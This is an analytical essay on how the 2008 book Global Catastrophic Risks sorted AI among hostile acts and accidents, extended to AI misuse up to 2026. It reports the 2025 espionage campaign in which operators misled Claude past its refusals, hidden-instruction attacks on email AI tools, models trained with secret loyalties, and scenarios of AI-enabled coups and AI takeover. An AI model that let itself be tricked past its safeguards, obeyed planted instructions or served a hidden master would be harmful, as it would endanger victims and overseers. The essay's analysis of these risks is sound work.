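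The two chapters also differ on how many people would hold the technology. Phoenix and Treder fear that so many individuals, companies and states could get nanofactories that at least one powerful owner would be insane, and they want to keep the number of owners small. Yudkowsky expects the first AI past a threshold to be able to suppress all later ones. The chapters partly overlap, though, because Phoenix and Treder also think that a lead of a few months might let one country disarm everybody else. Nanotechnology would then also leave a single power in charge, but it would be a human government with human motives. They mention a contrary argument, made by Mark Gubrud in 1997, that no country would get far enough ahead.

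Finally, nanotechnology could do almost any amount of damage. A burglar might use a diamond saw to cut through concrete, a terrorist might attack a stadium, and a war might kill everyone who lacked protection. Attackers could choose how much harm to do, so nanotechnology would be much more useful as a weapon than the all-or-nothing AI that the editors described.

Phoenix and Treder bring up AI on page 494 because they expect better computers to make it possible. They compare it with technologically enhanced humans who keep their competitive drives and seek power, then refer to Yudkowsky's chapter for the danger of "unwisely specified goals". So even this neighbouring chapter treats AI as a possible rival for power as well as an engineering mistake, and not purely as an unintended consequence.

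### Two chapters on disease

Disease is the only subject the editors clearly split between the two headings. They put natural pandemics (chapter 14, by the virologist Edwin Kilbourne) under unintended consequences and biological weapons (chapter 20) under hostile acts.

Bostrom and Ćirković did not class pandemics as risks from nature, although they admit on page 16 that most infectious diseases arise from nature "in some sense". Their reason is that germs could spread worldwide only after travel routes had connected all the inhabited continents. By 2008 a highly contagious disease could reach almost everywhere within days or weeks. They also cite Kilbourne on mass production, which could let one contaminated egg in a batch of cake mix make people ill all over a country.

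Kilbourne gives further examples of diseases that human progress made worse. Better sanitation delayed polio infection from infancy to later childhood, when the virus was more likely to cause paralysis. Malaria developed when people began farming and settled together near standing water, where mosquitoes breed. Doctors and patients who overused antimicrobial drugs helped create resistant germs.

Kilbourne, however, takes a less one-sided view of a more uniform world than the editors' summary suggests. Isolated communities suffered more than others in the 1918 influenza pandemic, perhaps because fewer of their members had been exposed to earlier strains. He also suspects that isolated communities could breed more transmissible viruses, and expects a more connected world to have fewer such communities. Human civilisation therefore both worsens and limits pandemics, which still supports the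 editors' decision not to treat them as purely natural.

Applied broadly, the editors' reason would move other risks too. The death toll from a super-eruption would depend on how much grain people had stored, yet the book kept volcanoes under nature. The difference may be that stored grain only limits the damage, while travel, farming and medicine affect whether a pandemic happens at all.

The book separates chapter 14 from chapter 20 by intention, but the two overlap. In chapter 14, Kilbourne discusses the anthrax letters of 2001, a hostile act that killed five people in the United States. The editors' summary of chapter 20, on page 23, lists laboratory accidents and natural diseases among the threats to biosecurity, along with state weapons programmes and "bio-hackers", and says that natural diseases had recently killed a million to ten million times as many people as the other threats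 combined. By number of deaths alone, the whole subject would belong under unintended consequences. The editors put biotechnology under hostile acts because of what people might soon be able to do with it.

In one example, Australian researchers who wanted to control the country's rabbits added a gene to the mousepox virus, hoping it would make animals sterile. Instead, the altered virus shut down the immune system and killed every animal, including some that had been vaccinated. Another group then made a version that killed all the group's vaccinated mice, even when they were given an antiviral drug. Although none of these scientists was planning an attack, their methods might help someone carry one out.

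Biological weapons also complicate the argument that the book classed AI as an unintended consequence because people could not control it. The editors put these weapons under hostile acts, even though they note that an infectious agent can spread far beyond where it is released, potentially worldwide. An attacker cannot aim it as precisely as a missile, and the mousepox experiments suggest that vaccinating one's own soldiers might not protect them.

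Losing control after an attack therefore did not exclude a risk from that heading. But someone who releases a germ usually knows roughly how it will affect people and intends that effect. The builders Yudkowsky describes do not know what their AI will do, because they are mistaken about the goals they have given it. The argument from control is stronger if it concerns this ignorance rather than just the inability to stop something once it has started.

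### Nuclear war by mistake

The book classes nuclear war as a hostile act, but much of chapter 18, by the nuclear-policy analyst Joseph Cirincione, is about wars that might begin by accident. On page 382 he puts the threat of global thermonuclear war near zero, and he then describes how one almost started in January 1995.

Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for a missile from an American submarine. Boris Yeltsin became the first Russian president to have the "nuclear suitcase" open in front of him. He had only a few minutes to decide whether to launch, and he concluded that the radar was wrong.

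Cirincione warns that this could happen again, because both countries still kept thousands of weapons ready to launch in under fifteen minutes. He quotes a timetable from Bruce Blair, a former American missile-launch officer. The crews who watch for attacks have three minutes to reach a preliminary conclusion. An officer then has thirty seconds to brief the American president, who has at most twelve minutes to decide. A Russian president would have even less time and would rely on early-warning systems in serious disrepair.

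A much smaller accident could also be a global catastrophe by the editors' standard. Cirincione describes one Russian submarine firing twelve of its sixteen missiles without orders. Forty-eight warheads would hit eight American cities and kill about 6.8 million people through blast and fire. He thinks radiation could well kill as many again, bringing the total to nearly 14 million, above the editors' figure of 10 million. American commanders might not know the launch was a mistake, and might order an attack on Russia.

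On page 393, Cirincione writes that a nuclear war over Taiwan might result from miscalculation, but he describes any nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, the war that could kill the most people, as accidental.

There are still reasons to call such a war a hostile act. If Yeltsin had launched, he would have meant to destroy American targets, though only because he wrongly believed American missiles were on their way. If a technical fault or a rogue submarine commander caused the launch, the government would not have chosen to attack. But in all these cases the missile does what its designers built it to do, whereas a coal-fired power station that warms the climate was built to generate electricity.

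In their chapter on nuclear terrorism, Gary Ackerman and William Potter count inadvertent missile launches as nuclear accidents and list them separately from war between states (p. 402). The editors could have done the same and put a chapter on accidental launches under unintended consequences. Another danger in the terrorism chapter, that terrorists could trick a nuclear state into launching its missiles, would still have been hard to classify, because the terrorists intend the catastrophe but the government that carries it out is making a mistake.

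These cases suggest that the editors usually kept a technology together and chose the heading that matched its main danger. Nanotechnology and nuclear weapons, including their accidents, went under hostile acts. Disease was an exception, with a chapter under each heading. If the editors had sorted every scenario by intention, they would have had to split the nuclear chapter too.

If the editors followed this loose practice with AI, they could have classed it as an unintended consequence while accepting that someone might use it in an attack, as long as they thought a misdirected AI was the greater danger. A simpler explanation is that they had to classify the chapter they received, and Yudkowsky, who wrote it, worked on Friendly AI. A military analyst would have written a different chapter, which might have gone under a different heading.

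### What a second AI chapter would have had to assume

The editors could have split AI into two chapters, as they did with disease, by keeping Yudkowsky's chapter under unintended consequences and adding one on deliberate attacks under hostile acts. The extra chapter would have required several assumptions that Yudkowsky did not make.

The most important assumption is that attackers could direct the AI well enough to harm their enemies without destroying themselves. For a superintelligence, somebody would first have to solve much of the problem that Yudkowsky considered unsolved. The alternative was to write about weaker systems that people could direct without solving it.

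Those weaker systems would still have needed the power to cause a global catastrophe. The extra chapter would therefore have made more sense if its author expected gradual progress, which would give attackers time to use them before a superintelligence arrived.

Its author would also have had to say who the attackers were. If only a large laboratory could build or run a dangerous AI, the attackers would mostly be governments. If anyone could copy the program and run it on ordinary computers, they could include criminals and terrorists. Phoenix and Treder had already pointed out that a nanofactory design can spread quickly once it exists, because information costs very little to store and copy.

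The last assumption is that AI would add something to the weapons in the other chapters, which the book already partly covered. On page 491, Phoenix and Treder describe robot soldiers that could occupy territory without risking human troops on their own side. Some of these robots would be partly autonomous, and Phoenix and Treder worry that they would make war cheaper for an aggressor. They expected better computers to let even the smallest robots run algorithms that were barely in research in 2008. They also expected most of the effort of developing "smart" weapons to go into software.

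Today we would call much of this military AI. Phoenix and Treder also warned on page 484 that cheaper data processing could help a state track its people's every movement. Part IV therefore already covered hostile uses of AI, but under the name of nanotechnology. Phoenix and Treder treated these uses as the result of better hardware, which could be dangerous without anything like a superintelligence.

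### The Oxford survey of July 2008

A survey from the same summer also shows how people in the field divided these risks. The Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008, and launched the book on the first evening. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported participants' estimates of the chances of various disasters before 2100.

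The table gives the median answers, so half of those who answered each question gave a figure at least as high.

| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
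| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The median estimate for human extinction from all causes was 19%. These figures are weak evidence of the actual risks. The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom do not give the number of respondents. They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a question blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes may also worry more about them than other experts do. The survey is better evidence of which distinctions the people who wrote it thought were important.

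The Global Catastrophic Risks Survey asked separately about nanotechnology weapons and accidents. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction was ten times as high for weapons as for accidents. This agrees with Phoenix and Treder's ranking and with the editors' decision to put nanotechnology under hostile acts.

AI had only one question, which asked about the total number of people killed by superintelligent AI. Deaths caused by an AI that escaped its makers' control and by one that obeyed a dictator would both have counted, so the 5% median for extinction cannot show whether participants were more afraid of mistakes or of attacks. That median equalled the one for nanotechnology weapons and was higher than for any other cause in the table, so having only one question on AI does not mean that participants thought it unimportant.

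The survey directly compared weapons with accidents only for nanotechnology. It left nuclear war undivided, as it did AI, with one question for all nuclear wars, whether leaders started them deliberately or by mistake. It separated engineered pandemics from natural ones, but an engineered virus could either escape from a laboratory or be released by terrorists.

The AI figures suggest that participants shared the editors' view of how an AI disaster would end. The median chance of at least a billion deaths was 5%, the same as the median chance of extinction. For nuclear war, the figures were 10% and 1%. Apparently many participants thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. But the median for at least a million deaths was 10%, so they may also have allowed for smaller AI disasters, which the editors left out by presenting only safety or doom.

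Participants could also make suggestions to policymakers, and they disagreed about nanotechnology, AI and technologies to enhance human thinking. Some wanted governments to avoid funding these, while others, according to Sandberg and Bostrom, wanted crash programmes to make sure that the technologies ended up "in the right hands". People who gave that advice about AI must have thought that its owners would have some control over what it did, and that some owners would be worse than others.

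## Attacks by people using AI

Yudkowsky wrote very little in 2008 about people who might use AI to do harm, and he mentions malice mainly in connection with molecular manufacturing. On page 328 he imagines that a benign group of governments develops this technology and sets up worldwide defences against "malicious replicators", meaning self-copying machines that someone releases on purpose. The defences work, but the same technology makes very powerful computers widely available, and somebody uses one to build an unfriendly AI by brute force, which wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky treats the people who release replicators as enemies but gives no motive for the person who builds the AI.

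He comes a little closer to discussing attacks by people using AI on page 329, where he repeats the standard objection to controls on supercomputers, that only outlaws would then have them. On page 338 he jokes about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. But his worry here is still cheap computing, and a well-meaning but careless scientist would be just as dangerous as a mad one.

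This fits the kind of AI he had in mind, which nobody yet knew how to direct toward a chosen goal. On page 330 he also considers weaker AIs, about as clever as gifted people, and finds the danger fairly mild because a hostile AI would then be little worse than a hostile human genius. He still assumes that the AI itself is hostile, and does not ask what a hostile person could do with many such AIs working cheaply around the clock.

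### The 2018 report on malicious use

Ten years after the book, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) made misuse a subject of its own. People who worried about the distant future of AI were now writing with people whose job was to stop hackers. Several of the paper's twenty-six authors, including Miles Brundage, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had launched the 2008 book. Others came from the AI company OpenAI, a national-security think tank, a digital-rights group and a computer-security firm.

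*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that AI would make existing kinds of attack cheaper and more common, allow some new kinds, and change what a typical attack looked like. It covered only about the next five years, to 2023, and systems that people could already direct fairly well, so it could leave aside the problem at the centre of Yudkowsky's chapter. In 2025 Anthropic reported the first documented cyberattack in which an AI did most of the work. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, two of the twenty-six people who wrote the paper, had helped to found Anthropic in the meantime.

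### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers, to break into other organisations' computers. The fullest account is Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

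Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work of the attack. People chose the targets and made the main decisions, such as whether to go ahead with a break-in and what to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At its busiest, the system carried out several operations a second, faster than any human could. In a case Anthropic had described earlier the same year, people had directed the attack throughout.

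Those few minutes matter more to the classification than the hours. The operators decided whom to attack and why, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude had an aim of its own, as AI agents do in the cases where they cause harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, but the operators got round this by misleading it about the work's purpose. By the book's standard, the campaign was still a hostile act.

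The attackers' main difficulty was that Claude was unreliable. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. People had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic thought was still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The attackers could direct the model well enough to succeed a few times, but not well enough to rely on it. Their control over it was somewhere between that of a nanofactory's owner, who gets exactly what the file specifies, and that of Yudkowsky's builders, whose intentions hardly affect the outcome.

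Most of this relies on Anthropic's word. The company could see what the attackers did with Claude but not what else they did, and it named no victims. In the same report, it argued that defenders need models like Claude, which it sells. However, companies are usually reluctant to announce that spies have used their products. The estimate of how much work Claude did is probably the most reliable part, because Anthropic could base it on its own records. The attribution to China is harder to judge because Anthropic set out no evidence for it.

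### The rise in attacks in late 2026

A year later, attackers no longer needed a state's resources to do something similar. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers take software designed for testing an organisation's own defences and run it on cheap models that anyone can download, or on commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. One of these tools was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

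According to the NCSC, the tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run. A forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. But the agency also said that the attackers exploit no new weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools also generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, so defenders can spot them easily, though that would change if someone designed a tool that was harder to detect.

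The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of 5 December, describes attack campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), an executive order from the Trump administration directs the agency to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the title does not refer to superintelligence in the 2008 book's sense. The FBI identified no culprits and announced no arrests. Earlier that week, the American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

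These warnings include no totals, so outsiders cannot tell how fast the attacks are growing. Part of the rise may come from better detection, because investigators have learned to recognise the best-known tool, which sometimes leaves its name in the records of the computers it attacks.

The FBI explains that AI-enabled attacks rapidly string together several small mistakes in a system until the attacker controls it. On page 332, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence would combine its abilities much as a hacker combines weak flaws in a computer system. He imagined a machine acting for its own ends, whereas in 2026 people are using far less capable machines to carry out such attacks.

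### How far these attacks are from a global catastrophe

None of these attacks comes near a global catastrophe as Bostrom and Ćirković defined it. Anthropic, the NCSC and the FBI describe break-ins and stolen data, but they report no deaths and don't estimate the cost. The NotPetya worm of 2017, which didn't involve AI, was one of the most expensive cyberattacks on record. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, put the damage at about 10 billion dollars. Bostrom and Ćirković gave that amount as an example of a loss too small to qualify, and 10 trillion dollars as an example of one large enough.

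NotPetya also fits the book's headings badly. The American government blamed the Russian military, which seems to have been aiming at Ukraine, but the worm spread to companies worldwide. Whoever released it meant to do harm, but may not have intended much of the harm it caused.

To cause a catastrophe, attackers would first have to move from stealing information to shutting down services people depend on, such as electricity, water and payments. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Attackers would then have to hit many such systems in many countries at about the same time, and keep them down for longer than stocks of food, fuel and medicine last. Most of the deaths would come from the aftermath. Bostrom and Ćirković noted on page 1 that much of the damage in many kinds of disaster comes from effects on social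 order, and Hanson's chapter on social collapse describes how those effects spread.

AI would probably help attackers most with hitting many systems at once, because skilled hackers are scarce and software is easy to copy. It is less clear that AI would help them keep those systems down, since the people repairing them have AI too. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, noted that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). As of early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws. But David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the same agency, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

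Spies and thieves also have little motive to cause a general collapse, because a spy usually wants the target's computers to keep running and a thief wants there to be money left to steal. The attackers who might want a collapse are terrorists or a state already at war, and neither accounts for the attacks that the agencies have described in any detail.

A more direct attack would use weapons that already exist. Ackerman and Potter raised the danger that terrorists could trick a nuclear state into launching its missiles. Terrorists might try to do this by interfering with an early-warning system. AI could make that easier, though no public evidence suggests that anyone has come close. The deaths would come from nuclear war, so a historian might reasonably list them under that heading.

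### Biological weapons and the trial with novices

A single biological attack could kill more than 10 million people if the germ were contagious enough, because the disease would spread from person to person. People have been protected so far partly because few of those who would want to carry out such an attack have the skill.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI supplies that skill. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to a group that could use AI models from mid-2025 or a group that had only the internet. The groups had similar earlier experience, with average scores of 4.3 and 4.6 out of 30. Both then attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled parts of the work of producing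 a virus.

AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks. About four people (5.2%) did so in the group with AI, and about five (6.6%) in the group with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but chance could explain a gap of that size.

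The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect, but too few people in either group finished for it to rule out a moderate one. Four people with AI finished, compared with five without it. Even if ten with AI had finished, the difference could have been due to chance. The participants were also volunteers with a fixed amount of time, whereas a determined attacker might practise for years. Hong and colleagues studied novices, so their result is weak evidence about trained biologists, who need less help and could do more with it. The models in the trial were also more than a year old by December 2026.

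Another experiment gave a different result for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code on biological subjects that are useful in both medicine and weapons research. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and on many of the tests they scored close to or above human experts. People with AI did no better than people without it on a test of long written answers about viruses. Together, the two experiments suggest that the models gave beginners considerable knowledge but little laboratory skill.

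The companies that made the mid-2025 models had already taken a more cautious view. Anthropic and OpenAI each set a threshold for a model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached this threshold. OpenAI did the same with its ChatGPT agent that July, although it said it had no definite evidence. Both companies were judging their own products, but a company has reasons to play down such a danger, so its admission that it cannot rule one out deserves more weight than a reassurance would.

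These judgements are consistent with the trial, because a developer may be unable to rule out a danger even if it did not appear in a laboratory trial of 153 novices. Both the judgements and the trial concern a much earlier stage than a global catastrophe. To cause one, an attacker would have to want deaths on an enormous scale, obtain or make a suitable germ, and release it before the police intervened. The germ would then have to spread faster than governments could contain it. AI might help with several of these steps, but the trial tested only ordinary laboratory work that comes before most of them. Bostrom and Ćirković wrote on page 6 that there was no rigorous way to give the probability of a serious biological attack within a decade, and these experiments do not provide one.

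### Whether AI is only a tool for older risks

One could object that these attacks don't belong under the heading of AI. Spies stole secrets long before chatbots existed, and a biological attack is still a biological attack if AI explained the laboratory work. Terrorists use telephones too, but nobody lists the telephone among the great risks to humanity. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) fits this view, calling AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Horne likewise told the public that the danger was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

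If the reply is right, the 2008 placement looks better. The book already had a chapter on biological weapons under hostile acts, so its AI chapter needed to cover only the danger specific to AI, which is losing control of it. Cyberattacks fit this explanation less well because the book has no chapter on them, but that gap in its list of risks would exist even without AI.

The editors treated other technologies differently. Phoenix and Treder wrote mostly about war, surveillance and arms races, which are all much older than nanotechnology, but nanotechnology still got its own chapter. That makes sense, because cheap desktop factories would change who could fight and how much they could destroy. The book also separates nuclear terrorism from nuclear war, although the bombs work the same way and the main difference is who has them. By that practice, a tool should get its own chapter if it greatly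 changes who can attack or how much damage they can do.

AI has begun to change who can attack. Someone who needed a team of hackers used to have to find them, pay them and trust them, and any of them might refuse or go to the police. A model trained to refuse harmful requests partly replaces that safeguard, but the operators of 2025 managed to mislead one. There is much less evidence that AI has changed how much damage an attack can do, so the reply is mostly right about the cyberattacks of 2026. It would no longer be right about biology if a later trial found that novices with AI could do what now takes trained people, because there would be many times more possible attackers.

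A few attacks do depend on AI. The FBI warns that attackers can hide instructions in an email or an invoice, which the victim's own AI tool then reads and follows. Even this resembles the old trick of deceiving a clerk with a forged letter, but many organisations may be using the same AI tool, so instructions that work on one copy may work on all of them.

Another, practical reason to treat misuse of AI as a separate subject is that AI companies can act against it in ways nobody else can. In 2025 Anthropic spotted the espionage campaign in its own records, closed the accounts over the following ten days and warned the organisations affected. Neither a treaty on biological weapons nor a better firewall would have achieved that. But companies can do this only while attackers depend on their servers. Many of the attackers the NCSC describes now run downloadable models, so no developer can cut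 them off by closing an account. Defenders can use only the same measures against them as against any other hacker, which makes AI more like the ordinary tool described in the reply.

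## Rulers and insiders who use AI to take or keep power

The last chapter of the 2008 book, *The totalitarian threat*, is about people who hold power and want to keep it. The economist Bryan Caplan uses "totalitarian" for governments that try to remake human nature by turning self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. People resist this, so such governments rely on terror. Caplan puts civilian deaths at about 20 million under the Soviets, 25 million under the Nazis and 65 million in Maoist China. He thinks only a small part of this brutality was necessary for staying in power, so it makes sense that the editors filed the chapter under hostile acts.

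Each of those totals is well above the 10 million deaths that the editors considered clearly catastrophic. Yet Caplan writes on page 507 that totalitarian regimes probably don't count as a global catastrophic risk if they are bound to be short-lived. His standard is evidently stricter than the editors', because he worries about a regime that never ends. He suggests on page 517 that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

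### Why totalitarian regimes have not lasted

The main totalitarian regimes did not last very long, but Caplan thinks they could have. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war, and Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Communist rule was most secure when it performed worst and millions starved. It softened when new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for it. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards free markets, and Gorbachev began reforms he could not contain. Caplan concludes that succession is the great weakness of these regimes, since a dictator cannot be sure that the next leader will be as ruthless.

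He argues that new leaders softened mainly because freer countries existed. Senior party members were especially likely to see the outside world, and they lost faith in their own system when they found that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime can isolate itself, as North Korea has, but it then stops learning from foreigners and may fall so far behind that they can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government could escape this dilemma because, with no free countries left, it could stagnate without falling behind anybody.

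Technology might solve the succession problem more directly. Brain scans could expose party members with secret doubts, and genetic tests could keep independent-minded people out of the party. New drugs might make everyone more docile. If medicine could stop ageing, the same dictator could rule indefinitely, and Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao might then still be in power. He thinks better surveillance would help much less, because totalitarian states already kept their subjects in fear without it, and a camera will not reveal that a loyal-looking official has stopped believing.

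Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He would raise this to 10% if genetic screening for personality became cheap and governments regulated it extensively, and lower it to 3% if parents stayed free to decide. The number of independent countries affects his estimate much more. It is 0.1% if that number does not fall and 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these figures involve a lot of guesswork, but they show that he fears political unification more than any invention.

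Caplan mentions AI only in a footnote on page 512. Bostrom had suggested that a country with a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI might use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that the country could keep its monopoly for long enough. Yudkowsky argues in the same book that a lead of a few days might be enough. Caplan did not list AI among the technologies that could help a regime survive, though it fits his argument at least as well as brain scans do. A ruler could use AI to search everything officials write for signs of doubt, or replace many of them with software. AI that did scientific research might also let a closed country keep up with its neighbours without borrowing their ideas.

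### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the argument about AI that is missing from Caplan's chapter. They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. In Forethought's summary of the paper, they name leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. They think one could happen even in an established democracy.

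A forum post on *AI-enabled coups* starts from the premise that even dictators rely on other people. An army needs soldiers and a government needs civil servants, and a seizure of power fails if enough of them refuse to take part. If AI systems did these jobs, the person at the top would no longer have to win anyone over. Developers could make the systems loyal to that person rather than to the law or the institution.

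The loyalty could also be secret. Someone inside an AI company might train a model to serve one person while it seemed to work normally for everyone else. If the army then adopted the model, that person would have a hidden hold over the army. An inspector who noticed the model behaving oddly might struggle to tell whether someone had planned this or training had gone wrong, so it could be hard to choose between the book's two headings.

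A few senior people in a company or a government might also keep the most capable systems to themselves. They could use these systems to plan, persuade, break into computers and design weapons better than anyone else, and build up enough power to stage a coup.

In an interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), Davidson described several ways a takeover could happen. Plotters might turn a country's military against its government, or a private group might build its own armed forces. An elected leader might use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. This last kind would be the hardest to recognise, because there might be no single day when the leader plainly seized power. Caplan notes that totalitarianism developed gradually even in Nazi Germany, where the state tried to control almost every part of life only in the last years of the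 war.

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, watch the leading companies more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Sharing systems and using several suppliers would both divide power, much as Caplan wanted to keep the world divided into many countries. The rules would be hardest to apply to a head of state, whose own government would have to enforce them.

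### Objections to the coup argument

Caplan's footnote suggests the objection that rivals would soon copy any breakthrough, which would make it hard for a small group to keep the best systems to itself. But such copying would do little to stop a president whose soldiers and officials are obedient machines, because the president would need to overpower only the citizens at home, who may have no comparable machines.

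The plotters might also lose control of their own AI, as the builders in Yudkowsky's chapter do. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *AI-enabled coups*, argued that a human coup would make an AI takeover more likely. People who attempt such a coup have to trust the AI with a great deal of power, and they cannot easily have other humans keep it under control at the same time. A misaligned AI might then seize power for itself. The commenter did not claim that this risk would deter plotters. If the argument is right, a hostile act could lead to catastrophe as an unintended consequence.

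The whole argument is also a forecast, and no past coup has worked this way. Armies and ministries would first have to hand over much of their work to AI, which would probably take years and give legislatures and courts a chance to object. How much their objections could achieve depends on whether they have any say over the terms on which the government uses AI.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

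Anthropic and the American military argued over those terms in 2026. Their contract dispute raised the question of who may limit what a government does with AI, though it came nowhere near a coup or a global catastrophe.

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. But its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

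In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced he was designating it a supply chain risk.

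Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave results. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In a January essay, Amodei had called for firm limits to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", including in democracies.

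Hegseth argued that the president and the American people decide what the armed forces do, and that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. He had a point, since Davidson and colleagues count the leaders of AI companies among the most likely plotters, and few people would want such a leader to be able to overrule an elected government in wartime. But Anthropic had much less power than a veto. Lin found that its restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see what the military asked Claude, or change or shut down a model the military was already using.

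The Pentagon had nevertheless justified the designation partly by arguing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. By the time of Lin's ruling, the government had largely dropped this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect.

### The two court rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to bring its challenge in two courts. On 27 August 2026 the district court in California ruled for the company on nearly every claim. Lin held that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company the hearing it was owed beforehand. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but had no good reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own product. On 2 March Emil Michael, an under secretary, had written a memorandum calling Anthropic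 an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later he told Amodei "I think we are very close here" in an email about the contract.

The federal appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the risk that "overly constrained" models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

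In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and colleagues worry about machines that never refuse an order. The judges in the majority had almost the opposite fear, that a machine might refuse one. An army cannot rely on a model that stops working in battle, but a model that obeys every order removes the protection that reluctant soldiers now provide. Anthropic's restrictions did not settle this conflict, because a contract does not make a model refuse anything.

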